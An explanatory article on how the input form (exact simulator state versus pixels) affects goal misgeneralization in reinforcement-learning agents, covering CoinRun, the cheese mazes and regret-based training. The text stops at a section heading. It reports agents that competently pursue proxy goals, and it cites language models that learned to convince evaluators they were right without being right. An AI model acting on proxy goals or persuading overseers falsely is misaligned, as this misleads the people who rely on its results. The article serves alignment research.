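# Agents trained on simulator state and agents trained on pixels: how their goals generalize

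## What are privileged state, pixels and a learned goal?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in some world, receives a numerical score for the results, and changes over many attempts so that its score goes up. Very often the world is a simulation, such as a video game or a physics engine with a model of a robot in it. A simulation keeps an exact record of everything inside it, including the type, position and velocity of each object. The person training the agent can give it this record directly, or only the picture that a camera or screen would show.

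The choice between training on simulator state and training on pixels affects how much computing the training needs and whether the agent can run on a real machine. It may also affect which goal the agent pursues. This effect is harder to check because two agents with different goals can have the same training score.

### States, observations and rewards

In *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) explains the basic terms using a robot that drives up to a docking station. The state is everything about the present that helps predict the future, which here is the robot's distance from the dock and its velocity. The action is an acceleration command. A transition rule turns the current state and action into the next state, with some random noise. A reward scores each step, for this robot by subtracting points for distance, speed and effort. The policy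 is the rule that picks the action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

A raw sensor reading is not necessarily a state, as Lee points out. A still photograph of the docking robot shows its position but not its speed. The input the agent receives at each step is therefore called the observation, usually written as a function of the state, *o* = φ(*s*). In the formal set-up of *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), rewards and transitions depend on the state *s*, while the policy receives only φ(*s*). If φ omits facts that matter for choosing the best action, the agent works under partial observability.

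Privileged state consists of exact facts from the simulator that an agent relying on its own sensors would not have. Lee's examples include contact forces, exact velocities of the robot's links, the shape of the terrain, and the pose of an object (its position and orientation). Whether a fact counts as privileged depends on where the policy will run. Object positions are privileged for a robot that will work from a camera, but they are ordinary input for a program that will only play a grid game.

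*FOCUS* (2026), a method for training robot policies on colour-and-depth images, explicitly separates privileged state from the inputs available at test time. During training, the simulator supplies the privileged state, the robot's readings of its own body, a camera image and the previous action. At test time, the policy receives all of these except the privileged state. Trainers can use the privileged state before then, for instance through teacher-student distillation, in which a policy with ordinary sensors learns to copy one that had the exact simulator state.

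Some benchmarks offer the same task with either kind of input. In *RoboARC* (2026), a set of physical puzzles for robots, the "Standard" agent gets colour and depth images from four cameras at 848 by 480 pixels, along with 72 readings of the robot's own body. The colour images alone contain nearly five million values per observation. The "Privileged" agent can read the pose, size and velocity of every object. It can also rewind the simulator and try any sequence of actions any number of times, so a gap between the two agents' scores would reflect both advantages, not just access to the state.

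The reward usually comes from the true state, whichever input the agent gets. A game engine checks its own records to award points when the character reaches the coin, even if the agent gets only the screen. *AtlasVA* (2026), which trains models that take in images and text, keeps the reward and the agent's input separate. Its training code computes rewards from the simulator's exact coordinates, while the policy gets the colour image plus heatmaps and examples from a visual memory. Robots that learn in the physical world have no such records. But in a simulated comparison both agents can get the same correct feedback, in which case any difference in their goals must come from something other than the reward.

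### One maze in three forms

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues train a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The maze is a 13 by 13 grid of open squares and walls, with a border that brings it to 15 by 15. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1. If the shortest route takes *d* steps, the best possible return is γ^(*d*−1), where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, the best return is about 0.83 when the cheese is twenty steps away and about 0.96 when it is five steps away, so the best policy takes the shortest route.

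This maze can be presented to an agent in several ways. One is a short list of two coordinates for the mouse, two for the cheese, and 225 ones and zeros that map the walls. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead use a grid of true-or-false (Boolean) values, with three 15-by-15 layers, or channels, for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. The mouse channel is true only at the mouse's position. A third option is a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, which is the format Procgen uses. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built this suite of 16 game-like environments in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* to test how well agents cope with new levels.

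| Form of the input | How many numbers | What changes when the mouse moves one square |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates plus wall map | 229 | one number |
| Boolean grid, one channel per object type | 675 | two entries |
| Colour image | 12,288 | about 36 pixels |

"State versus pixels" sounds like a single contrast, but it mixes three differences, and the maze is simple enough to pull them apart.

The picture, the Boolean grid and the coordinates give the agent the same information, provided the artwork keeps walls, mouse and cheese distinct. Anyone with the picture could fill in the whole grid, and then read the coordinates off it. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) gives the exact condition for an observation φ(*s*) to lose nothing that matters, which is that the rewards and transitions depend on the state *s* only through φ(*s*), so that *R*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(φ(*s*),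 *a*), and likewise for the transitions. The full picture of the maze meets this condition, but a picture cropped to the few squares around the mouse does not, because the cheese may be out of view.

In real games, a single image often doesn't show the full state, in many cases because it doesn't show motion. An early version of CoinRun, a platform game that is now part of Procgen, displayed the player's velocity in the image. The Procgen version leaves it out, which makes the game harder. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the standard partial remedy for Atari games. It shrinks each colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels to a grey one of 84 by 84, then stacks successive frames so that movement becomes visible. Lee cautions that a short history of frames can supply context but doesn't guarantee a full state.

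Encoding is how the input represents the facts it contains. The table shows how much the encoding can vary while the information stays the same. Coordinates give the location of the cheese directly as two of the inputs, whereas a neural network given the picture first has to learn that a certain patch of about eighteen pixels is cheese, wherever it appears in the frame. *Craftax* (2024), a fast reimplementation and extension of an exploration game, comes in symbolic and pixel versions for this reason. Its designers regard the pixels as adding a layer of representation learning to the skills they want to test, and the symbolic version runs about ten times faster. Symbolic encodings also differ from one another. In a second maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues mark the position of a dish in six identical channels and that of the cheese in only one. The repetition adds no information, but it gives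 the dish a much larger share of the input.

The remaining difference is variation in appearance, or how much the look of things changes while the underlying facts stay fixed. Procgen selects new artwork as it generates levels, so the same kind of object can look different from one level to the next. The maze floor could be grey in an image of one level and tiled in an image of another, even if the Boolean grid were identical in both. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) isolates this difference by keeping the underlying states, rewards and transitions fixed and varying only the observation function φ. If a policy does well under some versions of φ and badly under others, the cause must be what the agent observes, because the task is the same.

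Most comparisons between state and pixels change more than one of these things at once. Suppose an agent given coordinates succeeds on new levels and an agent given images fails. The images may have left out a fact the agent needed, the network may never have learned to extract a fact that was in the images, or a change of wallpaper may have caused the failure. Adding cameras would help if a fact was missing, but not if the wallpaper was the cause.

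### Between the extremes

A conventional simulator can produce many kinds of output from the same state. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of learned world models, lists poses, depth maps, object outlines, collision events and reward signals among the outputs a program can request at any time. Outputs between exact state and raw pixels are hard to rank on a single scale, because each can be close to the state in one respect and close to pixels in another.

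An Atari 2600 console has 128 bytes of working memory, and an agent that reads them may have privileged information, meaning facts that never appear on the screen. But the bytes are unlabeled, so the agent has to learn which one holds the position of the ball. An object list, by contrast, names each object and gives its properties. An object-centric agent takes this list as input instead of an image. If software compiles the list from what is visible on screen, it is far easier to use than the image but contains no extra facts.

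A depth image records distance instead of colour. In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026), a humanoid robot acts on a depth image of 48 by 84 values, with distances clipped to between 0.2 and 2.5 metres. This input leaves out most paint and texture, but it still shows the scene from only one viewpoint. The expert policies, which are trained first, get noiseless simulator state and, instead of the depth image, a height map of the ground with 17 by 11 points, which is also privileged state even though it is laid out like a small image. Standard depth renderers leave out the robot's own body, so a simulated camera in the head would see through its arms and legs, and the simulation has to account for this to match the real robot's depth images. *DeepMind Lab* (2016), a three-dimensional game environment, provides colour pixels by default and lets researchers add per-pixel depth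 and the agent's velocity.

Text descriptions matter because language models can act on them, but even a careful translation from image to text can change the information as well as the encoding. *GlyphBench* (2026) presents the full Craftax game as pixels, as text from the game's original text renderer, or as a window of 9 by 11 characters with one character per location. The three formats show nearly the same view, but the pixels show light fading gradually, whereas both text formats hide everything below a brightness cut-off.

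### What counts as a learned goal

Training gives an agent rewards rather than a goal, so "the goal it learned" is shorthand for what its behaviour appears to aim at. Training may not determine which goal that is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also train mice on mazes in which the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" call for the same moves in almost every level. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, meaning an unintended goal that earns nearly the same reward during training. A distinguishing level is one in which the two goals call for different behaviour, such as a level with the cheese somewhere else.

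Goal misgeneralization can occur after a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those that come later. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the case where an agent earns little reward after the shift because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize something other than the reward it trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, since otherwise it fails for lack of ability. This second definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally.

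A capability failure occurs when an agent stops acting competently. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in a certain order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it followed the bot and scored worse than if it had stood still, even though its observations included the negative rewards it was receiving. This is why safety researchers worry more about agents that competently pursue the wrong goal than about incompetent ones.

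A misspecified reward is a separate fault, which can be distinguished from a misgeneralized goal by the agent's score. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent with a misspecified reward scores highly while behaving in an unintended way, because the reward itself was wrong. An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly even though the reward was right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of misspecification in which feedback on language models' answers made the models better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct, but did not make them correct more often.

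Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for whether a failing policy still has a goal. They compare how well two explanations fit the path it takes. In the first, the policy is pursuing some goal, averaged over all the goals it might have. In the second, it is a "device" following fixed reflexes. They define goal misgeneralization as low reward combined with a better fit for the first explanation. They tried the test on scripted paths in a 20 by 20 grid. The probability of goal-directed behaviour was 0.9999 for a walk to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a walker that wandered at random until it reached a memorized route. The computation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, so researchers mostly watch what agents do and count the outcomes.

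### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known case comes from CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained agents from images on 100,000 of these levels, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran competently to the end of the level.

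The generator varied the layout and obstacles of their training levels, which gave the agents robust skills. But the coin was at the right-hand end of every level, so this variety didn't help distinguish the coin from the end of the level. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, the researchers reported that goal generalization was "greatly improved", and more random levels improved it further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the 2% as enough to prevent the failure.

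The result is striking because an agent that ignored the coin would have lost at most about 2% of its training reward. But it covers only one game, and Langosco and colleagues did not try smaller shares of distinguishing levels. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the failure sometimes persisted when the share was small but nonzero.

The agents' behaviour in this simple game fit both "move right" and "go to the wall at the end", and it took a further experiment to distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent carried on through, so the policy was to move right. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest value to positions just in front of the wall. One training run had therefore produced two different proxies, neither of which was the coin. A proxy can also be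 a colour. In a maze from the same paper, agents that had trained on a yellow line mostly chose a yellow gem over a red line.

Research has since moved from single cases towards predicting an agent's behaviour from the way it was trained. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attempts this for more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments. The CoinRun experiments did not compare images with exact state, because all of the agents worked from images. An agent given the coin's coordinates might have gone for the coin, but in every original training level those coordinates would also have marked the right-hand end.

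## Why might the form of the input change which goal is learned?

In the original CoinRun levels, running to the right and seeking the coin earn the same reward, so the reward alone does not determine which goal an agent learns. The form of the input may also matter, because the learner's biases select among goals that fit the training data equally well, and the encoding of the input is one source of those biases.

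### Training data that fit several goals

The function a neural network computes depends on its parameters. Shah and colleagues consider two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, that both do well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Good performance in training doesn't determine which setting the network ends up with. That depends on inductive bias, meaning the kinds of solution that a network and its training method tend to reach, and on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters.

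An agent can learn the wrong goal even if the two goals don't earn exactly the same return in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale rewards so that returns lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals. A policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly is also optimal in every other level, so on average it loses at most α. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, then it can stop at the proxy policy. They deliberately leave inductive bias out of this proof, so it shows that training can produce the wrong goal but not how likely that is.

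Langosco and colleagues list two necessary conditions for a goal to misgeneralize. The training levels must vary enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not later. They regard both conditions as weak, since most real tasks meet them, and conclude that the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias. They expect agents to learn proxies that are easier than the intended goal, either because they use simpler features or because the agent achieves them more often.

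Encoding matters because it affects which features are simple, as with the cheese's position, which coordinates give directly and an image does not.

### A linear example

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how this could work. Suppose a program scores each square of the maze from seven inputs, one for the cheese and six identical ones for a dish. Each input is 1 if its object is on the square and 0 if it isn't. The program multiplies each input by its own weight and adds the results to get the score. In training, the cheese and the dish are always on the same square, which should score 1, while empty squares should score 0.

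All the weights start at zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the current error times that weight's input:

Δ*w*ᵢ = η (1 − Σ*w*ⱼ) *x*ᵢ

Here η is a small step size. On the square with the cheese and the dish, all seven inputs equal 1, so all seven weights change by the same amount at every step. They stay equal, and training ends when they add up to 1, with each weight at 1/7.

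When the two objects are on different squares, the square with the dish scores 6/7 and the square with the cheese scores 1/7. An agent that walks to the highest-scoring square will go to the dish every time, although no training example favoured the dish over the cheese. With only one dish channel, each object scores 1/2 and the agent has no preference.

A weight of 1 on the cheese and 0 on the dish would have fit the training data just as well. Gradient descent starting from zero weights instead ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which spreads the credit over all the inputs that were active together. A single dish channel with the value √6 (about 2.45) in place of 1 also gives the dish 6/7 of the credit, so the effect doesn't depend on repeated channels.

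The example is only a limited guide to deep networks. If some training examples had separated the two objects, the only perfect fit would have been 1 for the cheese and 0 for the dish. The linear model would eventually have reached it under either encoding, though slowly if such examples were rare. A deep network starts from random weights and multiplies them through many layers, so its reliance on the dish need not be proportional to the number of dish channels. It may also keep a bias that the data could have corrected. In a maze, an agent's own movements also determine what data it gets. So 6/7 is not a forecast of how often a trained agent would choose the dish, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that extra dish channels made the wrong goal more likely under ordinary training.

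### Predictive and available features

The cheese and the dish indicated the right score equally well and differed only in how much of the input they took up. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these two properties predictivity and availability. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data, and its availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

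How easily a property can be recovered from an untrained network can predict whether the network will learn it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied image classifiers using pictures of objects with ten possible shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Before training, a linear readout from the network's upper layers recovered colour best, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on pictures in which two of the properties each predicted the label perfectly. Networks that could use colour or shape mainly represented colour, and networks that could use shape or texture mainly represented shape. In some layers, the neglected property became harder to recover than it had been before training.

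A network can rely on the more available feature even when it is less predictive. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a network 32 binary inputs. Half carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer could read, and the other half carried a hard one, which required a nonlinear calculation. When the hard feature matched the label 90% of the time and the easy feature matched it only 80% of the time, the network still relied more on the easy one. This matters for goals because a proxy is often slightly less predictive than the real goal. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner of their maze, agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

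Hermann and colleagues varied availability directly, making a feature more available by increasing its magnitude or less available by applying nonlinear transformations to it. They count repetition as a kind of magnitude, which fits the √6 version of the dish. Since some reliance on a correlated feature is statistically justified, they measured only the reliance beyond that of an optimal classifier. Linear networks stayed close to the optimum on data in which the two features sometimes disagreed. Adding one layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, produced a clear bias towards the more available feature, and the bias was stronger in deeper networks.

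In one test, the features were the colours of a circle and a square, and the size of each shape determined how available its colour was. An image network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when its colour was somewhat less predictive. Pixels therefore give large objects an advantage that they don't have in a Boolean grid with one entry per object. In CoinRun, this may favour the wall at the end of a level, which is much taller than the coin.

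Hermann and colleagues also prove that when two features are equally predictive, a ReLU network is always biased towards the more available one. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks, depends on several approximations, and shows little about the size of the bias.

Later work supports the distinction but also complicates it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. In the linear example, the kernel is the number of active inputs that two squares share, and a square with only the dish shares six out of seven with the training square. The kernel splits what a network learns into separate patterns, and the error on each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλ*t*), where η is the learning rate, *t* is training time and λ is a number specific to the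 pattern. Lim and colleagues find that shortcuts tend to be patterns with a large λ, so networks learn them first. When the examples within each group varied a lot, shortcuts also kept a large influence after training, including in linear networks, so the near-absence of bias in linear models is not a general rule.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report an easy and a hard feature through separate outputs. The networks learned both almost perfectly, but the easy feature still accounted for far more of the variation in their internal activity. Training on the hard feature first reduced this difference. Across their experiments, changing the architecture or optimizer sometimes shifted or even reversed such biases. How available a feature is thus depends on the learner as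 well as the input.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks that learn from labelled examples, and it may not fully apply to agents that learn from delayed rewards. The closest evidence for such agents is in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, which reports agents that associate reward with irrelevant features of the observation.

### What exact coordinates make easier

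Exact state might be the safer input, since an agent that never receives colours or backgrounds cannot use them as proxies. But exact state could also make other proxies more available, most obviously a fixed coordinate. *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution* (2018) reports that convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, failed badly at translating between a pair of coordinates and a single marked pixel. They succeeded once they had extra channels containing each pixel's coordinates. "Go to column 1" may therefore be a harder goal to learn from an image than from a list that includes the mouse's column.

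How the columns are numbered can matter too. Suppose a linear rule is trained to predict how many columns the mouse is from the cheese, and the mouse walks until the prediction is zero. The inputs are the mouse's column, the cheese's column and a constant 1. The weights start at zero, and in training the cheese is always in the corner column.

If the corner column is number 0, the input for the cheese is always 0 during training, so its weight never changes and the mouse goes to the corner wherever the cheese is. If the corner column is number 1, the input for the cheese is identical to the constant, so the two share the credit equally. When the cheese moves eight columns away, the mouse stops four columns from the corner, halfway to the cheese. If the numbering runs the other way, so that the corner column is number 13, the input for the cheese gets 169/170 of the credit and the mouse stops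 almost exactly at the cheese. In all three cases, the input carries the same information and the fit to the training data is perfect.

One way to weaken such proxies is to give positions relative to the agent. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares absolute and relative coordinates for agents that take lists of objects as input. In the Atari game Asterix, an agent with absolute coordinates has to learn separately, at each location, what a cauldron five pixels to its right means. Shifting all the absolute coordinates while keeping the relative layout made performance collapse for agents trained on absolute positions and made no difference to agents trained on relative ones. This collapse does not necessarily mean that the agents had learned a wrong goal. Relative positions should also help less in tasks where absolute location matters.

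*Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) found a similar benefit in a grid world where the view scrolled with the agent. Scrolling also hid parts of the room, so a control experiment used a scrolling view large enough to show everything. Average test performance was 0.64 with the full view and 0.60 with the partial one, not a significant difference. This suggests that the benefit came from the frame of reference rather than the amount of information, although the comparison used too few training runs to rule out a small effect of the hidden squares.

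### Predictions for three kinds of failure

Langosco and colleagues describe several kinds of proxy in their experiments. Some are simple movement rules, such as "move right" in CoinRun or "go to the corner" in the maze, which can be grouped as proxies in the action space. Others come from ambiguous observations, where two visible features both identify the goal. The rest are instrumental goals, which help the agent reach the reward but which it pursues for too long. If availability works in agents as it does in classifiers, the encoding should matter more for some of these kinds than for others.

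The form of the input should matter least for proxies in the action space, such as "move right." An agent that moves right has to detect obstacles, but it doesn't need to know anything about the coin. Giving it the coin's coordinates would make the intended goal easier to learn, but the proxy would still require less information. "Go to the corner" should be somewhat more sensitive to the form of the input, because the agent needs to know its own position, and the numbering example shows how much the form of a coordinate can matter.

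The form of the input should matter most when observations are ambiguous. The maze agents that chose a yellow gem over a red line could have learned either the colour or the shape of their training target from the input. In an image, each pixel's values give its colour directly, whereas shape depends on how neighbouring pixels fit together. The agents' choice of colour fits the classifier results, and *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the preference to individual colour channels. An object list could instead give colour and shape one entry each, or repeat the shape six times, which should push the choice towards shape. Leaving colour out of the list would remove the proxy, but it would change the information as well as the encoding.

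Instrumental goals should fall in between. In the Keys and Chests game, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Giving the agents exact counts of keys and chests would probably not have prevented this, because keys were always scarce in training. The encoding still had some influence, since the screen displayed the keys the agent was carrying, and some agents spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. An agent that received its inventory as a separate number would not see those keys on the screen and so would not try to reach them.

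These predictions would be wrong if CoinRun agents began to seek the coin just because an object list replaced the image, with the coin still at the end of every training level. That result would mean that encoding matters more for proxies in the action space than predicted. A fair test would keep the information and the levels the same and train many agents on each encoding, since random starting weights can also change which goal an agent learns.

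## Do agents that see the exact state still learn wrong goals?

Agents that see the exact state can still learn wrong goals. In the mouse mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the agent receives the exact positions of the walls, the cheese and itself. When nearly every training level had the cheese in the top left corner, the trained mouse tended to go to that corner in new levels too, wherever the cheese was. Poor perception can't explain this failure, because the input was complete and included no artwork to interpret. One of their experiments also comes close to a fair test of the effect of encoding, because it changed how much of the input an object took up without changing the mazes or rewards.

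### Three mazes without pictures

All three environments use a 13 by 13 grid. The level generator puts a wall on each square with a probability of one in four, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. The agent is a convolutional network that takes a Boolean grid as input, and this grid contains all the information needed to choose the best move.

In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy goal is the top left corner of the maze. Cheese on a Dish adds a dish, which is under the cheese in most training levels, on a square that changes from level to level. Only the cheese earns a reward, but touching either object ends the episode, so when the two are apart, a mouse that goes to the dish first gets no reward.

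Keys and Chests adapts the game of the same name by Langosco and colleagues. Keys are again scarce in most training levels and plentiful in the test levels. The proxy goal is to collect keys for their own sake. The keys the mouse is carrying appear in a separate channel, which should make them hard to confuse with keys on the floor.

### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. They call it *C*-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than *C* short of the best possible return for the intended goal.

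The definition is deliberately one-sided because the question is whether training on a level can teach the agent to give up the proxy. Moving the cheese out of the corner doesn't help if walls completely surround it, because no policy gets any reward and a mouse that heads for the corner does no worse than any other. About 7% of the levels with randomly placed cheese are unsolvable.

By their first theorem, ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy if α, the share of training levels that are *C*-distinguishing, is no larger than ε, the shortfall in average return that training tolerates. If the share of *C*-distinguishing levels rises to β after the shift, and all other levels before and after it are non-distinguishing, this policy falls more than β*C* short of the best return for the intended goal.

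Suppose that 1% of training levels and all later levels are distinguishing, with *C* at 0.5. The policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 afterwards. Training that allows a loss of 0.01 therefore does not rule out this policy.

The policies in this theorem receive the complete level as well as the current state, so better information can't remove the problem. This information lets the agent represent the right policy, but the wrong policy is still available and scores almost as well.

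### How many distinguishing levels were enough

The theorem shows that agents can learn a wrong goal, so the researchers ran experiments to see when this happens. For ordinary training they used domain randomization, which here means drawing new levels from a fixed mixture throughout. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with comparison runs at 0% and 100%, and tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

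| Maze | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish, with six dish channels | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

A 10% share is large. Judging by the training settings, each run in the corner maze used about 1.5 million levels. At a 1% share, the cheese was outside the corner in roughly 15,000 of them, and ordinary training still produced mice that favoured the corner.

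These agents kept scoring well on the kind of level that dominated their training, so they had not simply become incompetent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured the agents' proxy return on the distinguishing levels, which is the score they would have earned if the proxy had been the real goal. This score, which was not used in training, was high where the true return was low. Keys and Chests has no single obvious proxy score, so the researchers counted the keys the mouse carried and found the same pattern.

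In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough for agents that learned from images. Comparing that figure with these thresholds gives almost no evidence about whether exact state makes agents more likely to learn wrong goals, because the games, their level generators and the proxies all differ.

The difference between the corner and dish results probably comes more from what each maze requires the mouse to learn. In the corner maze, the cheese is nearly always in the same place, so the mouse can do well without using the cheese channel. In the dish maze, the dish and the cheese move around together, so the mouse has to read the position of at least one of them from the grid. Once it does, a modest number of corrections may be enough to shift it from one object to the other.

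More training helped a little. In the dish maze, when distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of training levels, agents trained beyond the usual 200 million steps gradually stopped pursuing the dish. When distinguishing levels were rarer, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training worked less well than 200 million steps of most of the alternative methods described below. This fits the linear example, in which rare examples would slowly correct the weights.

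### Changing only the number of dish channels

Cheese on a Dish is adapted from the maze in which agents mostly chose objects by colour instead of shape, but it uses a Boolean grid, which has no colours. If the cheese and the dish each had one channel, swapping the channels would not change the input in any level where the two objects share a square. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wanted a clear case of the wrong goal, so they removed this symmetry by copying the dish's position into extra channels. Their main experiments use six, and the 1% threshold applies to that version.

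According to an appendix to the paper, all the training methods were fairly robust with a single dish channel, even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding channels made ordinary training significantly more likely to produce a mouse that pursued the dish.

The one-channel and six-channel grids encode the same information differently. Copying the channel turns the first grid into the second, and deleting the copies recovers the original. Objects look the same from level to level in both versions, which also share the same walls, rewards, moves and level generators. The only differences are the number of entries that mark the dish, which rises from one to six, and the size of the grid, which rises from 900 entries to 2,025. Neither missing information nor changes in appearance can therefore explain the difference in behaviour.

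Each additional channel adds weights to the network's first layer. Those weights are the likely mechanism, as in the linear model, where the six dish inputs together got 6/7 of the credit. The deep network also favors the dish, but the linear figure assumes that no training levels distinguish the dish from the cheese. With six channels, about 1% of such levels in training was enough to bring the mouse back to the cheese. The encoding therefore creates a bias that the data can overcome, and it matters most when almost no training levels distinguish the two goals.

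Agents can also learn a wrong goal without an unequal encoding. In the corner maze, the mouse and the cheese have one channel each and the corner has none, but the wrong goal persisted even with a much larger share of levels that distinguished it from the intended goal. Giving every object the same number of channels would not have prevented this.

Repeating the intended object's channels might produce the intended goal even if no training level separates the cheese from the dish, though the dish maze experiment did not test this. Suppose the cheese had six channels and the dish had one, and the two objects shared a square in every training level. The training data would be identical to the original data except that the labels "cheese" and "dish" would be swapped, so any preference the network developed for the repeated object would now be a preference for the cheese. This fix would be fragile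 because it works only against proxies that depend on another object's channels, and a designer may not know what the proxies are.

The larger omission is a version with images. Each channel of the Boolean grid isolates one kind of object, so the mouse doesn't have to learn which patch of colour is the cheese. In an image, the cheese and the dish would share three colour channels and differ in size, shape and colour. Giving the dish extra channels and drawing it larger both increase the number of active inputs. But the two changes may not have the same effect, because a convolutional network applies the same filters across neighbouring pixels but has separate weights for each channel. The obvious next experiment is to draw the same levels as pictures and repeat the training with dishes of different sizes. The existing result shows that encoding can change which goal an agent learns from exact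 state, but it doesn't show whether pixels would make the wrong goal more or less likely.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

If agents learn wrong goals because distinguishing levels are rare, one remedy is to search for those levels during training. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible return minus the return it gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is far from the corner, so searching for levels with high regret will find distinguishing levels even if nobody has identified the proxy.

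Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem covers an idealized version of this search, called minimax expected regret. An adversary chooses the mix of levels that gives the agent the most regret, and the aim of training is to find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum also earns a return within ε of the best possible under every later mix of levels, however often the goals diverge.

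A policy that receives the whole level can act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels the adversary could choose, including the mix the agent meets later.

Full information strengthens the guarantee here, unlike in the first theorem. Suppose two levels look the same to the agent but require different moves. No policy can have zero regret in both, and the adversary may concentrate on this unavoidable loss. The guarantee then weakens from ε to ε + *g*, where *g* is the unavoidable regret in the adversary's worst case minus the unavoidable regret in later levels. A full picture of the maze would keep the original guarantee because it contains the same information as the grid, but a picture cropped to the squares around the mouse might not. In principle,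 the guarantee depends on what information the agent receives and not on how it is encoded, though in practice one encoding may still be harder to learn from than another.

The practical methods are only approximations. Prioritized level replay keeps a store of levels and returns to those with the highest estimated regret. A more flexible method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. Both need an estimate of the best possible return. The researchers tried using the highest return the agent had achieved in that level, and the exact best return, which they calculated from the maze with a shortest-path algorithm. The exact calculation uses privileged state, but a trainer could still use it for an agent that receives only images.

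In the corner maze, every regret-based method worked when distinguishing levels made up 1% of training levels, while ordinary training failed. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. In the dish maze, extra dish channels made little difference to the regret-based methods. The search found distinguishing levels about as often as it did without the extra channels, so the agent received enough correction to outweigh the bias in its input.

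The estimates can also be inaccurate. In Keys and Chests, a mouse rarely gets a high score by chance in a level with few chests, so its best past score is a poor estimate of the highest possible score. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. When the original mixture had no distinguishing levels, the methods could succeed only if their edits could create some. Even agents that did well overall still failed at particular cheese positions. A regret-based run also took about twice as long as an ordinary one.

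### Shields without monsters

In 2022, Shah and colleagues described two cases in which agents learned wrong goals under full observation. Both were in small grid worlds where the agent received an exact grid with a channel for each type of object.

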